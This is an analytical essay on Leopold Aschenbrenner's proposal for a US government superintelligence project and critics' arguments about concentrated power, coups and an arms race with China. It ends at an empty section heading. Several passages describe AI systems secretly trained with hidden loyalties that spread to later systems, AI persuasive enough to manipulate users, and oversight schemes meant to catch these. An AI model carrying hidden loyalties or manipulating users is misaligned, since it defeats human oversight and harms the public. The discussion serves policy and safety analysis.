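# Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for a US government superintelligence project, and its critics

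## What Aschenbrenner proposed and why

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, is a 165-page essay about how artificial intelligence will develop up to 2030. The chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" covers competition with China, and "The Project" covers a US government effort to build AI systems far smarter than any human. Aschenbrenner predicts that the government will start such an effort within a few years, and he defends it as the country's least bad option.

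Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their makers. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. By his account, reported in The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated this as a leak. He published the essay that June and launched an AI investment firm alongside it, so he is not a disinterested party, as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

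Aschenbrenner says he based the essay on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. It therefore contains no inside data from OpenAI, and its forecasts depend on the trends and historical comparisons he sets out.

### The argument

The case for a government project runs as follows:

1. AI systems able to do the work of an AI researcher will arrive around 2027.
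2. Those systems will speed up AI research so much that superintelligence follows within a few years at most.
3. A country that gets there months or a few years before its rivals gains a decisive military advantage.
4. China can compete, by building more power capacity than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.
5. Startups cannot provide the security, the safety or the legitimate chain of command that superintelligence requires.
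6. Therefore the US government has to take charge of the effort.

Aschenbrenner uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and with it nearly any job that a person can do remotely. His forecast, in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, extrapolates from OpenAI's models. He likens GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. Between the two, "effective compute" (the computing power used in training, multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) grew between 30,000-fold and a million-fold. Computing power for the largest models and algorithmic efficiency were each rising about threefold a year, so effective compute was rising about tenfold a year. Four more years at that pace would multiply it by 10,000. He thought still larger computing clusters were plausible, and his best guess was a factor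 of 100,000 by the end of 2027. He also expected further gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as letting a model use a computer or reason at length before it answers.

The growth rates are the firmest part of the forecast and come from public estimates. Inferring abilities from them is much less certain, because nobody has measured how much effective compute separates a model at the level of a high-school student from one at the level of an AI researcher. Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with schoolchildren flawed. He also saw a "very real chance" that progress would stall as labs ran out of internet text to train on. Trent Kannegieter objected in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) that the forecast depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

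Aschenbrenner next predicts an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes very fast once AI systems do AI research themselves. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he calculates that the chips in service by 2027 could run AI systems equivalent to perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred employed at a leading lab. He expects this workforce to do a decade of algorithmic research in a year or less. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest humans.

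In Aschenbrenner's account, a million times more labor would bring only a tenfold speed-up, because research also requires experiments, and the automated researchers would have no more computing power to run them than their human predecessors. He considers this the most serious bottleneck, but argues that the systems would choose experiments better, make fewer mistakes and test more ideas at small scale. He reports a good objection from a friend, James Bradbury: universities already have many machine-learning researchers who contribute little to frontier progress, presumably because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that academics mostly worked on other problems and did not know what the labs knew.

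A second worry is that ideas get harder to find. He answers with a rough calculation that algorithms improved about a hundredfold in four years, while the number of researchers at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold improvement takes only ten times the effort, and each improvement also multiplies the automated workforce, progress can sustain itself. But the calculation treats researchers as the only input. By his own figures, the computing power behind the largest models also grew about a hundredfold over four years, which presumably accounts for some of the improvement. He also gives a slower version, in which partly automated research speeds up work by half or more in 2026–27, threefold in 2027–28 and tenfold in 2028–29.

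Aschenbrenner's military argument, in the *Situational Awareness* chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", uses the 1991 Gulf War as its main comparison. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and ample time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers but destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. By Aschenbrenner's figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died, and the coalition lost 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. He attributes this to the coalition's technological lead of 20 to 30 years in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

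Aschenbrenner thinks that with superintelligence, billions of automated scientists could work through a century of military technology in less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would match the technological gap between the two sides in the Gulf War. If the intelligence explosion is quick, he thinks a lead of months might be decisive.

The Gulf War showed that a generation's advantage in weapons can overwhelm a large army, but Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner believes that superintelligence would defeat even a nuclear deterrent, with sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage launchers, and thousands of interceptors. Nobody has built these weapons, so his claim is mostly conjecture. His closest precedent is the interception of about 99 percent of some 300 missiles that Iran fired at Israel.

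Aschenbrenner's case for haste rested on competition with China. In mid-2024 he rated Chinese models as comparable at best to those from second-tier American labs, but he thought China could catch up once its leaders took AGI seriously. Chinese manufacturers could already make chips with perhaps a third to a half of the performance per dollar of their Nvidia equivalents. He worried more about electricity. He expected the largest training cluster of the decade to need about 100 gigawatts. In ten years China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity stayed almost flat.

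America's advantage was its algorithms, which Aschenbrenner estimated were worth a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger and considered trivially easy to steal. The theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, would be even worse, because they are a file on a server and whoever copies it has the model. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he says the scenario that most keeps him awake is China stealing the weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion and starting an explosion of its own. Unlike the figures on power capacity, which describe something that had already happened, a full Chinese effort was an assumption, and Aschenbrenner presents it as one. He grants that Beijing might prove incompetent or stifle AI with regulation, but advises planning for the opposite.

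### Why he thinks the companies cannot do it

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is reason enough for a government project. Google DeepMind, which he thought was perhaps the best-protected lab, placed itself at level 0 on a scale where level 4 offers some chance against a determined major state. Reaching level 4 would require data centers cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would have to work in a SCIF (a sealed facility for handling secrets), undergo intense vetting and give up some freedom to leave. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably still steal the weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them. In Dwarkesh Patel's June 2024 interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he recounted writing a memo that called OpenAI's security egregiously insufficient and sending it to board members. He said the company gave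 him a warning over the memo and later cited that warning as the reason it fired him instead of cautioning him again.

Aschenbrenner argues that a commercial race is a safety risk because it gives rival labs an incentive to rush through the intelligence explosion. He says a joint effort could delay a training run by some months if its measurements looked worrying. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changes weekly, and he compares managing the intelligence explosion to fighting a war. He admits that he is not confident a government project would handle it competently either.

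Aschenbrenner's remaining concern is the chain of command, meaning who has the authority to direct a system and who can overrule them. He argues that a chief executive with sole control of superintelligence could overthrow the US government, and that the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He would prefer superintelligence to be controlled by the institutions that already control the armed forces.

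Companies could need the state's help without the state running the project, and Patel pressed Aschenbrenner on this point. Patel's alternative was for several companies to keep competing, with the government helping with security and officials having a say before each large new training run. Aschenbrenner responded by asking whether a company's chief executive would be the one to launch a cyberattack on Chinese data centers. This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is primarily a weapon. Someone who expects slower progress, or expects the technology to spread through the economy before it decides any war, can accept everything Aschenbrenner writes about lab security and still prefer Patel's arrangement.

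### What The Project would look like

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the government to move late and then very fast. His two precedents are Covid and the atomic bomb. In early 2020 officials played down Covid, but within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than a tenth of GDP. The bomb took longer. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received $6,000 for research, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941. For AI, he expects the trigger to be some frightening demonstration, such as a model that helps novices make bioweapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs.

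His dates vary a little from chapter to chapter, but the main sequence is this:

| Period | What Aschenbrenner expected |
|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | AI brings large technology companies more than $100 billion a year |
| 2026–2027 | Washington seriously debates an "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| Late 2026–2028 | The Project gets under way |
| 2027–2028 | AI agents begin to automate software engineering and other office work widely |
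| 2028–2029 | The intelligence explosion is in progress |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists |

Aschenbrenner imagines a joint venture between the AI labs, the big cloud-computing companies and the government, modeled on the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Despite his comparison to the Manhattan Project, he does not think nationalization (state ownership of the companies) is the most likely form, though he does not rule it out. The labs would "voluntarily" agree to merge (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the trillion-dollar computing cluster would go up at record speed.

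In his conversation with Patel, Aschenbrenner named another model, Operation Warp Speed, the American program that paid private companies to develop Covid vaccines quickly. Patel had raised it as the one part of the pandemic response that worked, because the private sector led it. Aschenbrenner accepted that companies would lead. The government would keep control of military uses, but once the dangerous period had passed, the same companies would sell civilian applications, as Boeing built bombers for the air force and then used the technology for its 707 airliner.

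### The offers to other countries

Aschenbrenner proposes two circles of foreign partners, both modeled on nuclear history. The inner one follows the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The AI version would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and other NATO democracies for their industry. These allies would contribute talent and resources, and would check how Washington used the result. The Quebec Agreement is a better precedent for pooling resources than for accountability, since it was a secret pact between two leaders. Aschenbrenner himself notes that Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project and recommends against repeating that.

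The wider circle is modeled on Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, and on the later treaty system to keep them from building bombs. The United States and its allies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with other countries, including non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against those that signed up. In return, those countries would agree not to build their own, make safety commitments and accept limits on applications with military uses. Aschenbrenner calls the outcome a nonproliferation regime, meaning rules that keep a weapon from spreading to more states, and he expects American power to enforce it.

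Aschenbrenner would wait to offer China a deal until both sides could see that the democratic coalition was going to win, because he thinks an earlier treaty would be too easy to break. The United States would guarantee noninterference in China's affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits, in exchange for nonproliferation and safety rules. He told Patel that the deal would also cap China's computing power relative to America's, with AI systems helping to enforce it. China would accept because it had no better option left, and the United States would want the deal to avoid a last-minute race or a desperate attack on its data centers. Patel wondered whether China could believe such a promise from a country about to become so much stronger, and Aschenbrenner answered briefly that AI systems would help enforce that too.

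### A prediction and a recommendation

"My main claim is not normative, but descriptive," Aschenbrenner writes of The Project, and one of his section headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". He predicts that the national security state will take over the development of superintelligence, whatever anyone in San Francisco would prefer. But he spends far more of the chapter on the normative claim that this is better than the alternatives. Under the heading "Why The Project is the only way", he concludes that it is "the only sane one" of the available options. He also draws a normative conclusion from his prediction: if the project is inevitable, he reasons, an early start is better than a late one. With Patel he was more hesitant, and spoke of "very mixed feelings" about whether a government project would be good.

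For the prediction to come true, officials need only come to believe that superintelligence is near and decisive in war. They could launch The Project even if they were mistaken. The recommendation is sound only if those beliefs are correct and a government effort would be safer than what it replaced. Covid and the Manhattan Project are evidence only for the prediction. They show that the US government can act suddenly and on an enormous scale, which is some reason to take the prediction seriously, but two cases in which it did act are little evidence of how often it fails to.

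The prediction also covers a wide range of outcomes. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the project could take the form of nationalization, a public-private partnership, a defense contractor's relationship with the Pentagon or a government effort that absorbs all the researchers. Nearly any close involvement of the security agencies would satisfy the loosest of these. Merged labs, a secure site and trillions from Congress are a much bolder forecast. His recommendation depends on this version, because separate companies with government contracts could keep racing each other. In *V. Parting Thoughts* he calls the whole scenario the single most likely one, and adds that he has almost certainly got important parts of it wrong.

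Aschenbrenner says he is unsure how many allies would join and whether the government would realize what is happening a couple of years before the intelligence explosion or in the middle of it. When Patel asked what people outside the project could offer in trade to companies whose technology was decades ahead of theirs, Aschenbrenner said that he did not know and that it would be "rough". Patel also asked who would make the technical decisions once several rival research teams had merged. Aschenbrenner pointed to Google's merger of its two AI labs, Brain and DeepMind, which was somewhat messy but had good results.

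The largest gap in the proposal is how The Project would be controlled. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials, and he counts on Congress's power over the budget, the courts and the First Amendment as further checks. He also wants the AI systems to follow the Constitution and refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers must. He does not work out who could halt a training run, who would decide what counts as an unlawful order to a machine, or what would happen if the president and Congress disagreed. His chapter treats how the checks and balances would work as an open question, and he remarks that hardly anyone has tried to answer it.

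## Would a government project put too much power in a few hands?

Aschenbrenner's critics share his fear of what a private company might do with superintelligence, but doubt that the institutions that now control the armed forces could restrain a government that had it. Nobody has run a project like this, so both sides argue from theory and from comparisons with armies and nuclear weapons. They can identify ways someone could seize power or be stopped from doing so, but cannot show in this way how likely any of them is.

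### The argument from existing institutions

Aschenbrenner opposes leaving superintelligence to companies partly because he fears a chief executive could overthrow the government. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Project*, he asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He adds that the labs have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could go rogue unnoticed.

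He points out that the government already has this kind of power. The US military could take over the country or kill nearly all its civilians, but it does neither. He credits the Constitution, the courts and norms such as generals' refusal to follow illegal orders, which he says have "withstood the test of hundreds of years". He calls this a Burkean argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted long-tested institutions over newly designed ones. He also notes that nobody restrains the government's nuclear power by letting private companies have their own nuclear arsenals.

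The safeguards Aschenbrenner would add to the checks government already has all have limits. Senate confirmation screens the project's officials before they take office but does little to restrain them afterward. Allied governments have leverage while the project needs their chips and factories, but less once it has systems that can design substitutes. Private firms would have to wait until the danger had passed to pursue civilian uses, and no independent company would have comparable systems before then.

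### How automation weakens the old checks

The most serious difficulty comes from Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship. The China chapter of *Situational Awareness* describes robotic soldiers and police who obey one leader perfectly, leaving "no more risk of coups or popular rebellions". In a footnote in *The Project*, he applies similar reasoning to companies, writing that a chief executive's coup would not need the cooperation of the lab's employees because AI would already be doing most of their work.

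Both passages depend on the observation that a ruler who wants to do something illegal normally needs other people to carry it out, such as soldiers to shoot, police to make arrests and engineers to run the machines. Any of them can refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Once machines do the work, the ruler no longer needs their consent. This applies to elected presidents as well as to dictators and chief executives.

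The Project would bring about this change. It would run on automated researchers and rebuild the US armed forces within a few years, when Aschenbrenner expects robot armies and drone swarms. A general who refused an illegal order would then have few human troops to withhold. The courts would be weaker too, because judges have no forces of their own and rely on officials to carry out their rulings. Congress could still cut off money, but that threat works largely because soldiers and contractors need to be paid, and an automated force would need far fewer of them. Governments needed large numbers of willing people to act throughout the hundreds of years of restraint that Aschenbrenner cites, and by his own forecast, The Project would end that need.

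Private labs would not be safer, because a chief executive with an automated staff would face even fewer limits than a president, who has to win elections and leave after two terms. The old checks would also remain for a while, since human soldiers and officials would still be in place while the first systems were being built. That gives Congress and the courts some time to set up replacements.

Aschenbrenner could therefore reply that the country should write new rules while the old institutions can still enforce them. Congress could specify by law what the systems may do and who may direct them. It could also require officials to get another branch's agreement before starting a training run or using a system inside the United States. His most interesting reply, which he gave Patel, is that the systems themselves should refuse unlawful orders. If that worked, it would replace the soldier's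 conscience with a more dependable safeguard, because every copy would refuse.

But it would also create a new weakness, because whoever controls the training of an AI system can change all its copies at once, while someone plotting a coup has to win over an army's officers one at a time. Built-in rules protect the public only if no one person can retrain the systems and outsiders can verify what the training put into them.

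### Routes to an AI-enabled coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine these dangers in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power in which AI does work that once needed many people's cooperation. The paper describes three ways AI could make such a coup possible. Forethought's earlier research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), helps show how merging the labs would affect each one.

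**AI loyal to one leader.** A head of state, or the head of another powerful institution, could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that openly answer to that one person. Aschenbrenner's robot army is the clearest example. A merged project would probably make this easier for a president, who would direct both the armed forces and the only supplier of their most capable systems. If there were several suppliers, at least one might refuse to cooperate. The merger would make it harder for a company's chief executive, who would no longer have the final say over the technology. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that military AI systems follow the law, that the armed forces buy them from more than one company, and that no single person direct enough of them to stage a coup.

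AI systems could have hidden loyalties, meaning that someone has secretly trained them to serve a person or group other than the government or public they appear to serve. They might pass this loyalty on to the systems they help to build, and it could spread into the armed forces before anyone noticed. Forethought thinks such loyalties would probably be easier to install undetected in a single project, because fewer independent experts would be able to expose them. Government-grade vetting and security might stop a lone employee or a foreign spy from tampering with the training, but would do little to stop the project's own leaders. The main safeguards in *AI-Enabled Coups* are outside audits that look for hidden loyalties and security strong enough to stop insiders from making secret changes.

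With **exclusive access**, a small group keeps the best systems to itself and uses them for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning. The group doesn't need to tamper with the systems, as long as nobody else has comparable ones. A merger does the most harm here, because it removes every Western rival with similar systems and the commercial pressure to sell the best models. The remedy is to share capabilities among several independent bodies and to show overseers what the systems can do and how the project uses them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid a single centralized project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to make any such project coup-proof.

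### One project or several

Forethought's note compares a single Western project with several competing ones. Its conclusions are less one-sided than the discussion of coups might suggest:

| Issue | Likely effect of one project | What could offset it |
|---|---|---|
| Racing among Western labs | Less racing, since no Western rivals remain | Regulation could also slow separate labs, and rivals sometimes compete on safety |
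| Racing with China | Unclear: pooled computing power could lengthen the US lead | China might centralize too, and bureaucracy might slow the US project |
| Security | Model weights probably harder to steal | A single project might attract earlier and heavier attacks, and the government could help to secure several labs |
| Power | More concentrated | Good design could limit this, but a later government could undo the design |

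The last row is the deciding factor for Forethought. A single project would have more resources than any one lab, and fewer outsiders would be able to judge its conduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply, so everyone else would have weaker tools. It would also be closer to the government, because there is only one president and the White House can work more closely with each project when there are fewer of them. The project and the government would then be less independent of each other, when each might otherwise have checked the other's power.

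A careful design could reduce some of these effects. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, or bar the project from lobbying and from investing in media companies. Forethought objects that such arrangements would last only as long as officials wanted them to. A company with competitors has to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly that shares its models because of a policy can stop when the policy changes. Forethought knows of no plan robust enough to stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once it has become very powerful.

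Even so, Forethought presents the work as a rough research note and calls centralization "probably net bad", with great uncertainty. It holds more firmly that nobody should be very confident that centralization would be good. It says its best guess could be wrong if only a single project could achieve adequate security, if regulation failed to slow a race among private labs, or if China did not speed up as much as the United States did. The conclusion also depends on the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI (systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend), which Forethought puts below 10 percent. Someone who puts it much higher could accept the whole analysis of power and still want one project, if they also thought merging the labs would make such a catastrophe less likely.

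Forethought also rejects Aschenbrenner's claim that The Project is inevitable. Rising costs would reduce the number of developers, but two could still make money if revenue exceeded twice the cost of building AGI. National security would draw the government in, but the government could use defense contracts or public-private partnerships instead of merging the developers. Aschenbrenner would count some of those arrangements as versions of The Project, so this disagreement is partly about definitions, but the dispute about power is about the merger itself.

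The best reply for The Project is that several private labs would also leave power with a handful of people. Aschenbrenner expects only "2-3 or so leading players" once computing clusters cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Three companies can restrain one another only if their systems stay roughly comparable and their leaders are willing to expose a rival. If the intelligence explosion is as fast as he thinks, the first lab to enter it could within months pull too far ahead for the others to restrain it. The country would then still have a single project, run by a chief executive instead of the government.

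Forethought shares this worry and suggests ways to help other labs keep up with the leader. A regulator could require the leading lab to offer cheap access to models close to its best, and to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute. Forethought believes that such rules, if well implemented, could make the risk of one lab gaining a decisive advantage very small. But the government would have to be strong and quick enough to impose them on the most powerful company in the world, during what Aschenbrenner expects to be an extremely chaotic year. The choice between one project and several therefore depends heavily on the speed of progress. If progress is slower, rival labs and regulators have more time to respond, and the case for a merger is weaker.

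Forethought also describes two compromises. A central project could do only the initial training and safety testing of models, then have to share them with competing companies. Alternatively, several companies could keep developing AI but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system, which is close to what Patel proposed to Aschenbrenner. Forethought's later *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examines a project shared between governments, which would give allies more control than Aschenbrenner offers them. Forethought does not plan to take most of that work further.

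### The nuclear chain of command as a model

Aschenbrenner says that only one chain of command has proved fit for a weapon this powerful, and he repeatedly compares controlling superintelligence to controlling the nuclear arsenal. The comparison raises a problem for him, because one person decides whether the United States uses nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the president can order a launch from anywhere on Earth without anyone's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, the president's advisers may offer counsel but must then transmit and carry out the order. The Service also notes that neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, although officers have to obey only legal orders.

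Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the president's sole authority and past reforms were meant to guard against rogue commanders and mistakes by the crews who handle the weapons. A similar system for AI could deal with the rogue employee Aschenbrenner warns about, and it would take the final decision away from chief executives. But it would do very little about a president who wanted to misuse the technology. The one remaining check on such a president is an officer's refusal to carry out an illegal order, and automation threatens that check.

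Gibbons reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons, that members of Congress have introduced bills to limit a president's power to use them first, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to decide. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* objects to sole authority, citing, among other things, the pressure on a president in a crisis, John F. Kennedy's use of strong painkillers and Richard Nixon's heavy drinking.

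In the system's defense, presidents have been cautious with nuclear weapons. *A Sobering Duty*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS of how each president dealt with this responsibility, found that most were horrified by the war plans they were shown and tried to avoid using the weapons. That record is reassuring about nuclear war but is weak evidence that presidents would show the same restraint with superintelligence. A nuclear strike would bring a president little except catastrophe, whereas an AI system that could find every dissenter or win every election would be useful every day. Aschenbrenner himself writes that the temptation to use such power would be terrible and hard for anyone to resist.

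Gibbons also uses the comparison against the companies. The heads of the leading AI labs, too, make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does its damage when a president orders its use, a released AI model does its damage later, when other people misuse it. A chain of command covers only the people inside it, so it could govern a secret military system much better than a product with millions of users.

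### Oversight in a national project

The most detailed attempt to design these controls is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which takes the idea of a national project seriously. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. The Harris brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI. They share Aschenbrenner's alarm about Chinese espionage but are much less confident than he is in existing institutions. They think the checks and balances of American democracy "simply fall apart" in the face of superintelligence, whether a company or the government controls it.

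Harris and Harris worry that misusing superintelligence would take very few people. One person could launch a crippling cyberattack or a mass persuasion campaign without anyone else approving it or even knowing. An official appointed for four years to supervise the project might end up with more power than any leader in history. The project's need for speed and secrecy makes oversight harder, because checks slow the work and secrecy limits how many people are informed. Harris and Harris conclude that the checks must be in place well before anyone needs them. They say these should include a way to halt development if there is a serious security breach, the systems look too hard to control, or the oversight itself seems likely to fail.

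They too start from the nuclear chain of command. They write that it does not always begin with the president, because base commanders or similar officers have authority to launch in some circumstances. This seems to conflict with the Congressional Research Service's account, but they link to *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg's memoir of Cold War nuclear planning, so they may be describing an older practice. They conclude that a project should settle in advance which urgent decisions a small team may make and which must go to someone accountable to voters.

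Harris and Harris also identify a difference between nuclear weapons and AI. The operators of a nuclear weapon choose little more than where to aim and whether to launch, so codes and keys can control nearly everything they do. But a person can ask an AI system for almost anything in ordinary language, so someone would have to check the content of the instructions. Harris and Harris leave open how to do this, how many people should approve a major decision, and who would test whether those people were under duress or foreign influence.

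More concretely, they propose that overseers speak directly to the project's researchers, because some labs, they say, now use their policy staff to filter what the government hears. They would also give researchers a duty to report problems and legal protection for doing so. Under their proposals, nobody would be allowed to consult a system alone if it became persuasive enough to manipulate its users.

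Harris and Harris still think that a US project would be safer than a Chinese one, which they expect to have no democratic checks. That supports staying ahead of China, but it doesn't settle whether the United States should have one project or several. They also report that most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They would limit its role to general supervision and close monitoring of security, control and the chain of command, with the leading labs as partners. The companies would then keep much of the daily control, even though most of the people Harris and Harris interviewed about the head of one leading lab considered that person unfit to run a government AI project.

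## Would it win an arms race or start one?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to beat China for the sake of safety as well as military power. He expects moments during the intelligence explosion when developers should stop and check that they can still control their systems, and he thinks only a country well ahead of its rivals can risk the delay. His critics reply that a declared American project would speed up the race and might provoke an attack. Most of the arguments on both sides are theoretical and rest on assumptions about China that can be tested only against what Chinese leaders and companies say and do.

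### Why Aschenbrenner prefers a lead to a treaty

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so if one had secretly built more, the other could still have destroyed it in return. A treaty that left both with none would have been much less stable, because the first to rebuild a few would have had a monopoly. He thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country that secretly restarted its program could win before anyone caught up, and each side would be tempted to cheat for fear that the other would.

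Aschenbrenner would rather rely on a lead large enough that the US could pause for safety and still be ahead. He suggests that safety might require a six-month delay during the intelligence explosion, and says the difference between a two-year lead and a two-month lead could be crucial. The following figures are only illustrative, and assume that China keeps working at full speed during an American pause, so each month of pause shortens the lead by a month.

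| Illustrative case | Lead at the start | Months China gains by speeding up | Safety pause | Lead afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lead | 24 months | 0 | 6 months | 18 months |
| Short lead | 2 months | 0 | 6 months | China ahead by 4 months |
| Long lead, but The Project rouses China | 24 months | 12 | 6 months | 6 months |

In the last case, the announcement of The Project leads China to reach superintelligence a year sooner. The United States can still pause and stay ahead, but a second pause of the same length would use up the rest of its lead. The Project might also lengthen the lead by preventing theft or pooling the labs' computing power. But this improves safety only if it adds more months to the lead than China's reaction takes away, and Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate how strong that reaction would be.

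Washington would also have to be willing to use its lead to work on safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that it would. They write that the Trump administration has declared its aim of "global AI dominance" but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

### How the plan could speed China up

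Political scientists use "securitisation" to mean presenting an issue as a threat grave enough to justify extraordinary measures. The size of the danger does not determine which issues get this treatment. Governments confined people to their homes because of Covid, for example, but not because of many other deadly diseases.

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied how great powers responded to threats to humanity as a whole. In his account, a government trying to secure its nation sees a rival state as the danger and tries to become stronger than it, while governments trying to secure humanity see the technology itself as the danger and hold back together. Sears found that great powers tended to fail against shared threats when they put national security first. After 1945, for instance, they could not agree on international control of atomic energy because each feared falling behind.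 They did better with the ozone hole and biological weapons.

Aschenbrenner writes that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win." If officials believe him, they will fund the race he predicts and China will have reason to respond, so his forecast could help cause that race. Even with a lead, officials who think national survival is at stake may never feel far enough ahead to pause. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after Germany's effort had failed, and around 1960 it worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

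Sears's cases show that putting national security first tends to coincide with failure, but they are weaker evidence that it causes failure. Governments may treat an issue as a matter of national security because they already have a dangerous rival, and the rivalry alone might have prevented cooperation.

The political commentator Richard Hanania did not think China was treating AI mainly as a security matter. He notes that Aschenbrenner admitted to Patel that publishing the essay involved a difficult tradeoff and said he hoped more Americans than Chinese would read it. Hanania thinks this hope misses the danger, because China's leaders could learn the essay's lesson by watching Washington act on it.

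Hanania's evidence is that Beijing often follows the West's lead. Western alarm about population growth inspired the one-child policy. After the scientist He Jiankui created a gene-edited baby and Western ethicists protested, China sentenced him to three years in prison rather than start a program to breed cleverer citizens. Hanania argues that if superintelligence was only two or three years away, China might not recognize its importance in time, so the best course was to secure the labs quietly.

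These examples are weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a technology with obvious military uses. The US can also no longer stay quiet about wanting to win at AI, since President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

### How racing could defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, grant Aschenbrenner's main assumptions and argue that they count against racing. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Such governments also have good reason to attack a rival that is about to build superintelligence.

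Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war, and all of them cause trouble for Aschenbrenner:

- **China does not understand what is at stake.** In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- **The United States hides its progress.** This is unlikely to work, because the project would need enormous data centers, power supplies and supply chains that China could watch.
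- **China thinks it can win.** The race must then be close, which leaves no time for a safety pause.

China can keep pace if it can steal American research, but preventing the theft would give it more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman think China might try a limited strike, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, in the hope of avoiding nuclear war. They cite a war game about such a race in which countries that were behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

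If the same assumptions hold, losing control of the technology is more dangerous, because a system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could presumably defeat the American ones too. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would probably require extremely fast progress, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control. They also share Forethought's worry about concentrated power, and warn that winning could destroy the liberal democracy the race was supposed to protect.

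Aschenbrenner sees much of this danger himself. In a footnote he writes that countries will have "a big incentive" to disable enemy computing clusters before a rival pulls away for good. He also sees a real chance that the final stage will take place during a world war, since observers expected China to be ready by about 2027 to invade Taiwan, home to much of the world's advanced chip production. His proposed deal with China might come too late to prevent a desperate attack, because a country that expects to lose has reason to strike while it still can.

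Rendall and colleagues are less sure that fear would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, and they seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over data centers that look harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a visible intelligence explosion would make governments more willing to take such a risk. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. If he is right, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race.

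### Two versions of the game

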